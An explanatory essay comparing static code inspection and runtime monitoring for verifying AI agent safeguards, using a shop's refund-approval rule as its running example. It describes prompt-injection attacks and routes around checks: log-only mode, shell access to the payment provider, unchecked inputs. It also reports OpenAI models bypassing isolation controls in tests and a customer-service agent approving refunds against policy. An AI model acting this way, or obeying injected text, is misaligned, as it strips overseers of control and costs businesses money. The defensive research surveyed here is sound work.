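# Static code inspection and runtime monitoring as ways to verify AI agent safeguards

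## Agents, their safeguards, and what it means for a safeguard to be enforced

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running commands, editing files or sending payments. Companies use agents to write programs, answer customers and do research on the web. Since a mistaken or manipulated agent can delete data or give away money, developers add safeguards such as approval steps and spending limits. A safeguard is any measure intended to stop or limit harmful actions. It can appear in an agent's source code and still have no effect when the agent runs. For example, someone may have switched it off in the deployed version, or the agent may have another way to take the action it was meant to restrict.

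An inspector can check whether a safeguard is enforced by reading the code and configuration before deployment, or a monitor can record what the running system does and compare the record with the rules. Both methods are older than language models, but agents complicate them because the model chooses the actions, and its outputs are not in the code.

### How an agent acts

A language model on its own only produces text. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) argue in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that it becomes an agent only when other software provides, at minimum, a memory that carries information from one model call to the next and tools for acting on the outside world. This software, called the harness, is an ordinary program that passes text to the model, reads its output and carries out the actions specified in that output. Claude Code and OpenAI Codex are two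 widely used harnesses for programming work.

The developer first writes a list of tools, giving each tool's name, description and arguments. For example, AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, a tutorial for Amazon's cloud service for running agents, defines a tool named process_refund that takes one argument, a whole number of dollars. When a customer writes in, the harness sends the model the customer's message and the tool list. The model may reply in plain words or with a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for the harness to perform a named action with given arguments, such as process_refund with an amount of 500. The harness reads the call and checks whether the rules allow it. If so, it runs the matching function and adds the result to the conversation. It then sends the whole conversation back to the model, and the loop repeats until the model replies without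 a tool call.

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for the Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI's guide to function calling describes the same arrangement and lists issuing refunds among the things a tool might do. For a few tools, however, including web search, Anthropic runs the tool-use loop on its own servers, and the developer normally sees only what ran and what came back. Developers may therefore be unable to read some of the code that carries out their agent's actions.

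The model receives a tool's description but not its implementation. Someone reading the source code can see the loop and the functions, but not which tools the model will call, with what arguments or in what order. The same code handles a refund of 20 dollars and a refund of 2,000. The model's choices depend on text that arrives during the run, some of it from strangers. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, planting instructions in material the model will read, such as a customer's email, and hoping the model follows them as if the developer had written them.

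### The refund rule

The running example is an online shop whose customer-service agent can look up orders and issue refunds. The shop requires a person to approve any refund above 200 dollars. Digital Today, a Korean news outlet, carried an account by IBM's Suja Viswesan of a similar case, in which a customer-service agent ignored the refund policy and approved refunds by itself.

In code, the rule takes a few lines:

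```
def handle_refund(order_id, amount):
    if amount > 200 and not approved_by_person(order_id, amount):
        return "Refused: a person must approve this refund."
    return pay_refund(order_id, amount)
```

The harness runs handle_refund each time the model calls the refund tool. pay_refund moves the money, and approved_by_person looks for a matching entry in a record that only staff can write to. The second line is an enforcement point, a place where software checks an action against a rule and can refuse the action.

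The model supplies the amount, but it must not supply the approval. If the tool had an argument called "approved", the model could fill in "true", either by mistake or because a customer's message led it to. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* makes this distinction for a discount rule. The customer's membership tier comes from a login token that the model cannot alter, while the order quantity comes from the tool call and needs checking. OpenAI likewise advises developers not to have the model fill in arguments that the program already knows, such as an order number.

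### Where a safeguard can sit

The shop could put its rule in any of six places, and they differ in what they act on.

Training and the prompt both act on the model. A developer can train a model to be wary of large payments, or can write "never refund more than 200 dollars without approval" into the instructions that precede every conversation. Both measures make the model less likely to request a bad action, but neither can block the request. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code states that the program enforces the permission rules, while written instructions affect only what the model tries to do. Gertler and colleagues likewise classify written instructions as context visible to the model, and add that a mandatory check needs a control outside the model's discretion. AWS goes further and recommends treating the model as an untrusted actor, because prompt injection or model error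 can defeat any safeguard that depends on the model behaving correctly.

The remaining four places act on the tool call or its effects. One is the harness code, which contains handle_refund. Many harnesses also read permission rules from configuration files, so an administrator can change a limit without changing the program. The outcome of a call may then depend on several settings. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents first runs hooks, which are checks the developer has written, and then applies rules that deny the call or require a person's consent. These rules apply even if a hook allows the call.

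A gateway is a separate program between the agent and its tools. AWS sells one, and its rule-checking feature became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The gateway intercepts each tool request and checks it against the rules before any tool runs. AWS concedes that checks inside agent or tool code are more robust than prompts, but argues that they become hard to audit when they are spread across many tools. AWS has a product to sell, but the point is fair because a reviewer can read one file of rules more easily than forty functions.

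Finally, the operating system can deny a process access to files or networks, whatever the program inside it attempts. This protection may not cover all of an agent's tools. The University of Vermont's guide to Claude Code explains that the built-in sandbox, a restricted environment that the operating system's kernel enforces, covers shell commands and every process they start but not the harness's own file-reading tool. Permission rules have to restrict that tool instead. The operating system could also block the shop's agent from connecting to the payment provider, but it could not distinguish a refund of 150 dollars from one of 250 dollars.

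A safeguard in one place does not make up for a missing one elsewhere. Gertler and colleagues note that a process can stay inside an intact sandbox and still destroy files it has no permission to touch, while an approval rule is no help once a process has escaped the sandbox. They also cite OpenAI, whose models bypassed isolation controls during internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026. In preliminary experiments afterwards, OpenAI found that the measured tendency to compromise systems outside the task could be more than a hundred times lower with a production harness and system prompt than in its research set-up. The figure comes from one evaluation that OpenAI designed itself, so it can't be generalized, but it does show that an agent's behaviour can depend heavily on the harness and prompt as well as the model.

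### Four conditions

A safeguard counts as enforced only if it is present in the source; it is active in the deployed version and set to block; it is complete, meaning that it runs before every relevant action; and its decisions are correct.

The refund rule would fail the test of presence if the shop had put it in the staff handbook and the prompt, but nobody had written the code that compares the amount with 200. Outright absence seems to be the less common problem. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 popular open-source agent projects. In 148 of them, a model could affect the host computer through commands. Of those 148, 137 contained some approval or authorization control, but only 103 had a sandbox or other isolation. The study recorded whether a mechanism existed in the repository and did not claim that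 it worked in use.

A rule may exist without being enforced. The shop might still be running last month's version, from before a programmer added the check. Engineers call this gap between the declared and running configurations "configuration drift". The check may also run without blocking anything. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes two separate settings in the company's gateway product. Each rule has a mode, ACTIVE or LOG_ONLY, and the policy engine that evaluates the rules has its own mode. If an administrator attaches the engine in LOG_ONLY mode, even rules marked ACTIVE can't deny anything. This lets a team try out a rule on real traffic before it can block customers. But if a team tests its refund limit this way and forgets to change the engine's mode afterward, the system will log a 2,000-dollar refund and let it through, even though the rule is listed as ACTIVE.

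Completeness fails when the agent can move money without passing the check. Suppose the shop's agent can also run shell commands, and the payment provider's access key is stored on the same machine. The model can then write a command that contacts the provider directly, and handle_refund never runs. Security engineers use the term "complete mediation" for the requirement that every sensitive action first pass a check. A gateway does not automatically meet this requirement, because the product described in AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* intercepts the traffic that goes through the gateway. Multiple routes are very common in practice. Dai and colleagues found overlapping paths to similar authority in 152 of their 157 projects, though they treat these as places that need review, not as confirmed vulnerabilities.

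The decision itself can also be wrong. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the stated requirement is that refunds be 500 dollars or less, but the rule beneath it permits only amounts below 500, so the system would refuse a refund of exactly 500. That rule is too strict, which is the safer mistake. The shop's programmer could make a rule too permissive by assuming that amounts arrive in cents and writing 20000 instead of 200. If the tool takes dollars, the agent could then pay out up to 20,000 dollars without anyone's approval.

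Some correctness failures occur because the rule was not stated precisely. Under a rule covering "any refund above 200 dollars", two refunds of 150 dollars on the same order should both pass the check, and they do. If the shop meant 200 dollars per order, the code is wrong. Cedar, the language in which AWS customers write such rules, cannot express a per-order limit because it evaluates one request at a time (InfoQ, 2026). Rules in Dogwood, a successor language, can use a session's history, for instance to keep a running total under a threshold. However, AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that the caller supplies the session's identifier and that a new session starts a new count.

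### The terms of the comparison

Static inspection means examining source code or configuration without running it, by hand or with an analysis tool. For the refund rule, an inspector would trace every path in the program that ends at pay_refund and confirm that each one goes through the comparison with 200. Rules are often written in a machine-readable language, such as Cedar, that software checks automatically. This practice is called policy-as-code.

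Runtime monitoring means recording and checking what a system does while it runs. A trace is the ordered record of events from one run. Monitoring becomes runtime enforcement when it can also block or change an action before it takes effect. The function handle_refund performs runtime enforcement, whereas a nightly report of unapproved refunds is only monitoring.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, represents an agent's plan as a sequence of actions π = (a₁, …, aₙ) and a safety property as φ. The task is to determine whether π satisfies φ, either before, during or after execution. For the shop, φ would be the property that, for every event i in the trace, if event i is a refund above 200 dollars, then some earlier event j is a person's approval of that refund. A monitor with a full trace can check this event by event, one run at a time.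 An inspector has the much larger task of determining whether every trace the system could ever produce satisfies φ, whatever text the model outputs.

Both methods can produce false alarms and misses. A false alarm is a report of a violation that isn't real, as when an analysis tool flags an unguarded call to pay_refund in a test file that never reaches customers. A miss is a real violation or flaw that the method fails to report. For example, a monitor that records only calls to the refund tool will miss a payment made through the shell.

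Advocates of inspection consider code the better evidence because reading it can expose a flawed path before any run has taken it or any money is lost. Those who favour monitoring hold that only the running system shows which safeguards are in force and how the model responds to them. The combined view, which AWS adopts for its gateway, is that engineers should write the rule in a language simple enough to analyse mathematically before deployment, and have software outside the model apply it to every tool call.

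## The case for inspecting the code before deployment

Static inspection is useful because the refund agent's source code shows how the program will handle any refund the model requests, even though it does not show which refunds the model will request. Before the agent can lose any money, an inspector can check even the paths that no customer or test has triggered. The inspection takes little effort to repeat whenever a programmer changes the code, and anyone with a copy of the code can redo it to check the result.

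*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this coverage on agents whose developers lay out the steps as a graph. Each node is a step, such as a model call, a tool call or a person's approval, and arrows show which step can follow which. To check that a person approves every use of a sensitive tool, the program removes all the approval nodes and searches the graph from the start. If the search can still reach the tool, some route avoids approval, and the program prints that route. Suppose the shop had added a shortcut for holiday returns that led straight to the refund tool. The search would find the shortcut even if no tester had tried a holiday return.

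The researchers also compared the search with ten random simulated runs of each of 18 workflows. The search found the violations that the runs exposed and one more, a missing human review on a path that the random runs did not take. The researchers wrote the workflows themselves and built typical defects into them, so the result illustrates the search's advantage but does not show how often it matters in practice.

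Scanning is fast enough for a team to check every proposed change and reject the ones that fail. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) scanned 22,009 lines of Python in 0.87 seconds, and *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) analysed 67 agent repositories containing 37,542 source files in 51 minutes on an ordinary laptop. Testing the agent itself, by contrast, means paying for model calls each time.

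Code inspection also lets an auditor or a customer check a developer's claim instead of trusting it, if the developer is willing to share the code. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,549 public agent repositories without running the agents. When they ran the rule-based part of the analysis three times on 264 of these projects, they got the same 340 candidate problems each time.

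### Tracing data from the model to the payment

Taint analysis is the standard technique for finding where untrusted data can go in a program. The inspector first lists the sources, the places where untrusted data enters, such as a web form. The tool then follows the data through the program, marking any variable that holds it or a value computed from it, until the program overwrites that variable with something else. A sink is an operation that could do harm with bad data, such as running a command or paying out money. The tool reports any path from a source to a sink that doesn't pass through a sanitising check, such as a comparison with a list of permitted values.

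Cui gives an example of three agent tools that each run a command on the computer. In the first, text supplied through the agent goes straight into the command. The second replaces that text with a fixed value, so the supplied text never reaches the command. The third checks the text against a list of allowed commands. A search for dangerous operations would treat all three alike, but taint analysis, which traces the supplied text through the code, can tell them apart.

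In ordinary software, the sources are mostly things that users send, but in an agent the model's output is also a source. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which model-generated text triggered long-known flaws in the surrounding program, such as command injection, where input data runs as a command. Agent Audit, a scanner built by Zhang, Nian and Zhao, therefore marks as sources both the values that model calls return and the arguments of functions that the model can call.

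The analysis assumes that the model could output anything. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains that ordinary taint analysis cannot trace untrusted text through a model, because the model may paraphrase or summarise the text, or choose its next tool because of the text without repeating any of it. Assuming that any output is possible avoids this problem but causes more false alarms, because the tool also flags outputs that no attacker could influence. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) tests a compromise, which is to predict whether text inserted into a given prompt can pass through the model's reply and reach a dangerous operation.

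The shop's refund code shows how the method works. Without the approval check, the function would be:

```
def handle_refund(order_id, amount):
    return pay_refund(order_id, amount)
```

The harness fills in both arguments from the tool call, so both are sources. Nothing changes or checks them before they reach the sink, pay_refund. The inspection tool reports this path even if none of the model's tool calls has ever been for more than 20 dollars.

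The shop's actual version puts the approval check in front of the payment:

```
    if amount > 200 and not approved_by_person(order_id, amount):
        return "Refused: a person must approve this refund."
```

The program reaches pay_refund only if this condition is false. That condition has two parts joined by "and", so it is false whenever either part is false. Writing o for the order and a for the amount, the inspector can conclude that for every o and every a:

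pay_refund(o, a) runs ⟹ not (a > 200), or a person has approved (o, a)

Because this argument doesn't depend on the model, its conclusion holds whether the model is reliable, confused or following instructions in an attacker's email. It will still hold if the shop switches models next month. An inspector can therefore establish something about every possible model output without seeing any of them.

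Taking "every a" literally can also reveal mistakes. Python has a special value called NaN ("not a number"), and NaN > 200 is false. If the harness accepted NaN as an amount, the request would pass the check and reach pay_refund without approval. A careful inspector would therefore want the harness to accept only positive whole numbers. Applying the same method to the check's own inputs would also flag an "approved" argument filled in by the model, because the condition would then depend on untrusted data.

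Many scanners detect a recognised check on the path but do not work out what it allows. When Agent Audit finds a known cleaning function, for instance, it multiplies its confidence in the warning by 0.20. Such a scanner would miss that a programmer had written 20000 instead of 200. Cui also warns that a visible guard may be incomplete or ineffective. Inspectors must also supply some facts themselves, such as that pay_refund moves money and that only staff can write to the approval record.

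### What scanners have found in agents

IAL-Scan, an endless-loop detector built by Hou and colleagues, shows how code inspection can account for every possible model output. An agent's loop normally ends only when the model stops calling tools, so a model error can keep the loop running, and the costs rising, indefinitely. The usual safeguard is a fixed limit on the number of rounds. IAL-Scan finds cycles in which a program repeatedly calls the model, uses tools or adds to the conversation, then checks whether an effective limit covers the whole cycle. An exit that depends on the model stopping does not count as a limit, because the model could output another tool call every time.

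In the 6,549 repositories, the rule-based analysis found 340 candidates. A language model, GPT-5.5, then filtered out those that looked harmless, leaving 74 reports. The researchers read the code behind each report and confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. One was in an assistant published by Nvidia that prompted the model again whenever its reply was empty, with no limit on retries. In the six mistaken reports, the tool had missed an existing limit, such as a framework's default of three rounds.

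About 92% of the final reports were correct, but that figure depends on the filter, since 272 of the 340 candidates were false alarms before filtering. The filter is also less consistent than the rules. Over three runs on the same candidates, the number of confirmed problems it kept fell from 68 to 64 and then to 60. An outsider can therefore exactly reproduce only the results of the rules, which include many false alarms. IAL-Scan also missed some real loops. A check of the extra alerts raised by two other methods, a coding agent and a language model reading files one at a time, found seven. There may be more, since nobody has read all the repositories by hand.

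Agent Audit looks for a wider range of problems, including unsafe data flows in tool functions, passwords left in files and configuration that gives an agent too much access. Its developers tested it on 22 samples containing 42 known flaws. It found 40 and raised six false alarms. Semgrep and Bandit, two widely used general scanners, found 10 and 11 flaws and raised no false alarms.

Much of the difference comes from what the tools scan. Semgrep found none of the 10 flaws in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, and one of the 12 exposed credentials. Agent Audit's data-flow analysis is fairly simple, because it follows data only within a single function. If the shop's programmer moved the payment into a helper function, the tool would analyse the helper alone and could not detect that the calling function had already checked the amount.

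A benchmark of 22 samples may also overstate a tool's accuracy, especially when the same team built both. Weak evaluation is common in the field. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 security analysers, found that 182 papers measured a tool's ability to detect flaws simply by counting the ones it found. Only 43 papers reported precision, the share of a tool's reports that are correct, and only 39 reported recall, the share of real flaws it finds. Agent Audit's developers reported both, but neither figure shows how the tool would perform on a large program they had not chosen.

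In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test using OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers and that can run commands, read files and send messages. They collected 446 published security advisories for it, each with the flawed code as it stood before the repair. They wrote agent-specific rules for Semgrep and for CodeQL, another widely used analyser, using only the 229 advisories published before April 2026, and then tested the rules once on the 217 later advisories. With standard rules, Semgrep detected 21.7% of the later flaws and CodeQL 13.8%. With the new rules added, Semgrep detected 66.8% and CodeQL 75.1%.

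This is better evidence than a benchmark built to demonstrate a tool, because the researchers finished the rules before they saw the test cases. However, the scoring was generous, because a tool received credit for any warning in a file that the repair had changed, even if the warning concerned something else. And all the flaws came from one program, so the rules may work less well on other agents.

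The results on OpenClaw's current code were much worse. The two extended scanners produced 3,473 and 3,756 warnings. The researchers examined 25 from each and judged three in each sample to be correct, a precision of 12%, though 50 warnings are too few for a precise estimate. The program has more than 16,000 files, and 21 of CodeQL's 104 standard queries, including the one for command injection, each ran for four hours without finishing. The researchers' own, simpler queries took seconds to minutes.

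### How common safeguards are in agent code

People can also inspect code by reading it, as Dai and colleagues did to get their counts of approval controls and sandboxes in 157 open-source agent projects. They defined a safeguard as any mechanism that constrains, validates or monitors actions influenced by the model, and they required each entry to cite something specific in the repository. The table shows how many projects had each of their six kinds of safeguard, out of those exposed to a risk that it addresses.

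| Safeguard | What it does | Risk | Projects exposed | Projects with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval and authorization | Requires explicit permission for a sensitive action | Effects on outside services | 156 | 143 (92%) |
| Browser and domain limits | Restrict the sites and session data an agent can use | Access to browser sessions | 119 | 87 (73%) |
| Plugin registration | Lists the extra tools and servers available to the model | Powers added by plugins | 144 | 105 (73%) |
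| Sandboxing and isolation | Confines actions to a restricted environment | Access to files | 153 | 107 (70%) |
| Permission and policy rules | Define which actions, files and tools the agent may use | Effects on outside services | 156 | 102 (65%) |
| Secret management | Keeps passwords and keys out of logs and tool results | Leaked credentials | 155 | 99 (64%) |

Tests of these safeguards were less common. Ordinary software tests appeared in 137 projects, tests related to security or safety in 95, and tests for prompt injection or similar attacks in only eight. The study has some weaknesses. A language model helped find relevant material, and the researchers did not measure how often independent reviewers would agree on the labels.

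Cui's figures look very different. In 67 repositories, the scanner found 23,866 sensitive operations, such as running a command or deleting a file, and detected signs of a guard for only 3,075 (12.9%). The two studies used different projects and methods, but their results are compatible. A project with a single approval prompt counts in the first row of the table, even if that prompt covers only a few of its sensitive operations. Cui's scanner also analyses code locally, so it can miss a guard in another part of the program.

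An operation without a visible guard may still be harmless, and Cui does not treat the 12.9% as an estimate of how much agent code is secure. Cui reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours under controlled conditions. One was a confirmed vulnerability and another was still under review. The other 20 did not count as vulnerabilities because of existing protections or limits on use.

### Missed flaws and missing rules

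The main objection to inspection is that scanners miss many vulnerabilities. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) gathers results from several studies of conventional software. Seven Java scanners together missed 70.9% of real vulnerabilities, and C scanners missed between 47% and 80% of 192 vulnerabilities. In another study, individual tools detected between 11.2% and 26.5%. False alarms are also common. *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust* (2026) found that on average 80.3% of the warnings from Rust scanners were wrong.

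Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, found an even lower detection rate. They had three language models write programs, tested whether the programs worked and were secure, and scanned them with Semgrep and Bandit. On the SecEvalPlus benchmark, 62% to 87% of the working programs failed at least one security test. The scanners flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of these insecure programs.

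Passing such a scan is therefore very weak evidence that a program is secure. One of the models produced 347 working programs over three runs, and 62.0% of them were insecure. The scanners flagged 12 programs, nine of which were insecure. Of the 335 that passed, 61.5% were insecure, almost the same share as before scanning.

The scanners flagged a much larger share of the insecure programs, 80% to 94%, on another benchmark, RiskyPy, whose creators had chosen tasks for which scanners raised warnings. The scanners also flagged many secure programs. A language model serving as the assessor judged 39% to 52% of the flagged programs that worked to be safe. The choice of benchmark can thus change the detection rate more than tenfold, which is a good reason to be cautious about Agent Audit's 40 out of 42.

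Defenders of inspection can reply that these studies tested a different task. The scanners searched for any known kind of flaw in programs they had no information about. The shop wants to know whether the code can send money without passing one particular comparison, and it can tell the tool which function pays and which function checks. Researchers have used the same approach to look for missing permission checks in the Linux kernel. The OpenClaw results support this reply, since the same two analysers detected three to five times as many flaws once they had rules written for agents.

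I find this reply persuasive for rules like the refund limit, but it assumes that the inspector's list of sinks is complete.

If nobody has specified that a shell command can also reach the payment provider, the tool will report that every payment passes the check. A tool can also make mistakes by relying on names. For one of the four frameworks, Xavier and colleagues recognise an approval step by the word "human" in its name, so a step called human_review could satisfy the rule even if it approved everything automatically.

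No code inspection tool can judge every program correctly, so its designers have to choose whether to risk false alarms or missed problems. False alarms are easier to defend because they take up reviewers' time, while a missed problem can cost customers money. But developers tend to ignore tools that raise many false alarms, as Lunghi and colleagues note, so it helps to drop the rules that perform worst. In the OpenClaw sample, all six correct warnings came from narrow rules, and the rules that produced the most warnings yielded no correct ones.

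Missing checks are a harder problem because they may leave no sign in the code. Zhang, Li and colleagues give the example of a list of forbidden items that lacks a needed entry. The code looks correct to anyone who doesn't know what the list should contain. Even with the new rules, Semgrep detected 37.5% of these flaws and CodeQL 50%. The shop would face the same difficulty if a programmer added a tool that issued store credit without approval. The function would look correct unless the inspector knew that the 200-dollar limit should cover credit as well as refunds.

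Defenders of code inspection propose writing the policy down. Once the shop states that any function giving a customer more than 200 dollars in value must first call approved_by_person, a tool can search for functions that do not. Many of the OpenClaw rules work this way and look for a risky operation in a function that lacks the matching check. They worked well on flaws involving symbolic links, which are files that point to other files and can lead an agent outside its permitted folder. Semgrep's standard rules detected none of the 15 such flaws, while the extended rules detected 13. For unwritten policies, Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that a tool could infer the likely rule from the rest of the program. If nine of the shop's ten payment functions called approved_by_person, the tool could flag the tenth for a person to review.

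## The case for monitoring the running agent

Code inspection can show that handle_refund, as written, checks every large refund, but the deployed agent may be running an older version or have its policy engine in log-only mode. Its behavior also depends on customers' messages and the model's outputs, which do not exist until it runs. A record of payments reflects the combined effect of all these factors. If the agent paid a 2,000-dollar refund on Tuesday without an approval, the safeguard was not in force that day, even if the code in the repository includes the check.

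A monitor also doesn't have to predict what the model will do, because it checks each tool call as the model makes it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the agent as a black box. The system works with any agent that acts through tool calls, because ordinary software can compare a call's name and arguments with a rule.

Runtime monitoring is especially useful to organisations that buy their model from someone else. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) points out that military buyers cannot rely on retraining a model that the vendor supplies and updates on its own schedule. The buyer can, however, control the interface between the agent and the systems it acts on. A proof about the refund code still holds after a model update, but it does not show that the new model has started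 requesting 2,000-dollar refunds. A monitor would record those requests on the first day.

### From a rule to a monitor

Runtime verification is the field of computer science that checks running programs against formal rules. An engineer starts by choosing which events to record. *How Good Are the Specs?* (Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues, 2016) studied Java programs, where the events were method calls and changes to stored values. For an agent, the events are mostly tool calls, their results and people's approvals.

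The engineer then writes the rule as a formula over the trace. For the shop it would be:

□ ∀o ∀a. (refund(o, a) ∧ a > 200 → ◆ approved(o, a))

The box means "at every point in the trace", and the diamond means "at some point up to now". This is the earlier approval rule, except that the approval must now match both the order o and the amount a. A tool can turn such a formula into a monitor, a small program that reads the events one at a time and stores only what it needs to check the rule.

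While the agent is still running, the monitor has only the beginning of a trace. It can therefore reach one of three verdicts on the run:

- **Violated:** no continuation of the trace could satisfy the rule.
- **Satisfied:** every continuation would satisfy the rule.
- **Not yet known:** some continuations would satisfy the rule and others would break it.

The refund rule stays in the third category while the agent can still pay money, because the next refund might break it. A rule that the agent must look up the order at least once is satisfied at the first lookup. If the rule is that every customer must eventually get a reply, the monitor can never report a violation during the run, because a late reply may still come.

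The monitor can determine whether a person has approved a particular refund at the moment the agent tries to pay it, even though the future is uncertain, because the approval depends only on the past. For this reason, Kekatos, Nikou and their co-authors use only rules about the past and the present state.

The refund monitor needs two states. A separate copy runs for each combination of order and refund amount above 200 dollars, and every copy starts in the Unapproved state.

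| State of the copy | A person approves | The agent refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Unapproved | Move to Approved | Report a violation |
| Approved | No change | No change |

Suppose a person approves 250 dollars for each of two orders, 1041 and 1042. The agent pays 250 dollars on the first but 900 on the second. The monitor would process the two runs as follows.

| Run | Event | Copy affected | Verdict on the run |
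|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | Approve 250 on order 1041 | (1041, 250) becomes Approved | Not yet known |
| Compliant | Refund 250 on order 1041 | (1041, 250) stays Approved | Not yet known |
| Compliant | The run ends | None | Satisfied |
| Violating | Approve 250 on order 1042 | (1042, 250) becomes Approved | Not yet known |
| Violating | Refund 900 on order 1042 | (1042, 900) is still Unapproved | Violated |

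A monitor that recorded only whether someone had approved something would have missed the second case. The separate copies prevent this. JavaMOP, the monitoring tool that Legunsen and colleagues used, also creates one monitor for each related group of objects.

Working through the states also shows that the rule allows repeated payments on one approval. If the agent pays 250 dollars on order 1041 a second time, the copy is still Approved, so the monitor reports nothing. The function handle_refund has the same gap unless staff delete approvals after use. To limit each approval to one payment, the engineer changes one cell of the first table so that a refund moves the copy from Approved back to Unapproved.

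This monitor could run just before pay_refund and block the $900 refund, but reading the payment provider's log afterwards would also reveal refunds that an old version of the code let through or that the agent made through the shell.

### Rules written for agents

AgentSpec, a rule language that Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed for agents, gives every rule a trigger, a condition and a response. The shop's rule might look like this:

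```
rule @large_refund
trigger process_refund
check
    amount_above_200
    !approved_by_person
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that makes the software consult the rule, here a request for a refund. The lines under "check" name ordinary Python functions, which can read the proposed action and the run so far. If all the conditions hold, the software carries out the response, which can be to stop the agent, ask a person, perform some other action or send the problem back to the model for another attempt.

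Wang and colleagues tested the language on three kinds of agent. The first writes and runs code, and they gave it 750 risky instructions covering 25 types of danger. It tried to run code in 422 cases. In 58 of these, it had not written the flaw the test asked for, and the rules correctly did not intervene. The rules intervened in 333 of the other 364 cases, or about 91%. The researchers then acted as the human reviewer and judged 58 of the 333 programs harmless, so roughly one intervention in six was unnecessary.

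The second agent controls a simulated household robot. Without rules, it completed up to 79% of dangerous tasks, such as pouring water onto a laptop, depending on the category. With rules, it completed none, and its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The third agent is a self-driving system, and the rules prevented violations in all eight traffic scenarios.

These results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the same tests. In a fairer trial, OpenAI's o1 language model wrote rules for the code agent after seeing a tenth of the cases. Those rules caught 87% of the risky code in the rest. Some misses occurred because the rules followed the examples too closely; a rule might protect the system files named in the examples but not similar ones. The model also wrote a robot rule that banned all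 pouring, which would stop the robot from watering a plant.

Progent, a system by Shi and colleagues, checks each tool call against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments and either allows or forbids the call. Rules that forbid take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. The shop could allow process_refund for amounts up to 200 and forbid it above 200, with an instruction to ask a person.

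For an assistant that does many different jobs, one fixed list would be too loose or too strict. Progent therefore has a language model write a list for each task from the user's request and revise it as the agent learns more. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account. The list allows reading email and posting to that account. If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, Progent blocks the call to send email because no rule allows it. The attacker's text might also lead the model to add a rule that permits the forwarding, so a separate program checks each revision against the old list. It applies changes that only remove permissions and requires approval for any others.

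Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks during banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little effect on the agent's ordinary work. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both tests the system automatically approved every widening of the list, to imitate a careless user. On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded when a person reviewed the first list and each widening. Only 6% of the revisions needed this review.

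The shop could not copy this arrangement directly, because Progent assumes that the user is honest, and the shop's user is a customer who may want an undeserved refund. A list derived from the customer's request would offer little protection, and the software should not ask that customer to approve the payment. The shop would need to use Progent's fixed rules, which a task-specific list cannot override, and send approval requests to its staff. Progent also does not prevent harm that an agent can do within its permissions, such as issuing a string of undeserved 150-dollar refunds.

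### Replaying recorded attacks

Progent's rules mainly check the current tool call, but a call that looks normal in isolation may be harmful because of what came before it. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) studied how well rules about the whole history work, using existing recordings of agents rather than running any themselves. They fed the recordings to MonPoly, an established monitor for formulas like the refund rule, and compared its reports with the data's existing labels.

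The recordings included AgentDojo runs and 483 attacks from STAC, a collection in which each tool call seems harmless but the sequence is dangerous. The researchers wrote five general rules, each requiring prior approval for one type of risky action: deleting something, disabling a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a setting or device.

| Recordings | Runs | Runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
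| AgentDojo, successful attacks on GPT-4o | 1,931 | 1,354 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o runs without an attack | 123 | 36 (29.3%) |
| STAC attacks | 483 | 347 (71.8%) |

Three other checkers flagged the same 347 STAC attacks, so a fault in MonPoly probably didn't cause the misses. The false alarms are a larger problem. Kekatos and colleagues consider a false-alarm rate of 29.3% too high for automatic blocking, though it might be acceptable for choosing which runs a person should review. In the banking tasks, the rules were almost useless for telling attacks from honest runs, because they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of honest runs.

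The cause was that the recordings contained almost no approvals. In AgentDojo, the agent gets one message from the user and then works alone, so nobody can approve anything. None of its 6,899 GPT-4o runs contained an approval, and only six of the STAC attacks did. When a recording contains no approvals, a rule against payment without approval flags every payment, just as a list of risky words would.

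This is a shortcoming of the attack collections, not of agents in general. The researchers also examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a set of airline and retail tasks in which the agent must ask the user before changing anything. In 52.5% of them, the user gave explicit permission before the change. These runs contain no attacks, so they cannot show how many attacks a monitor would catch.

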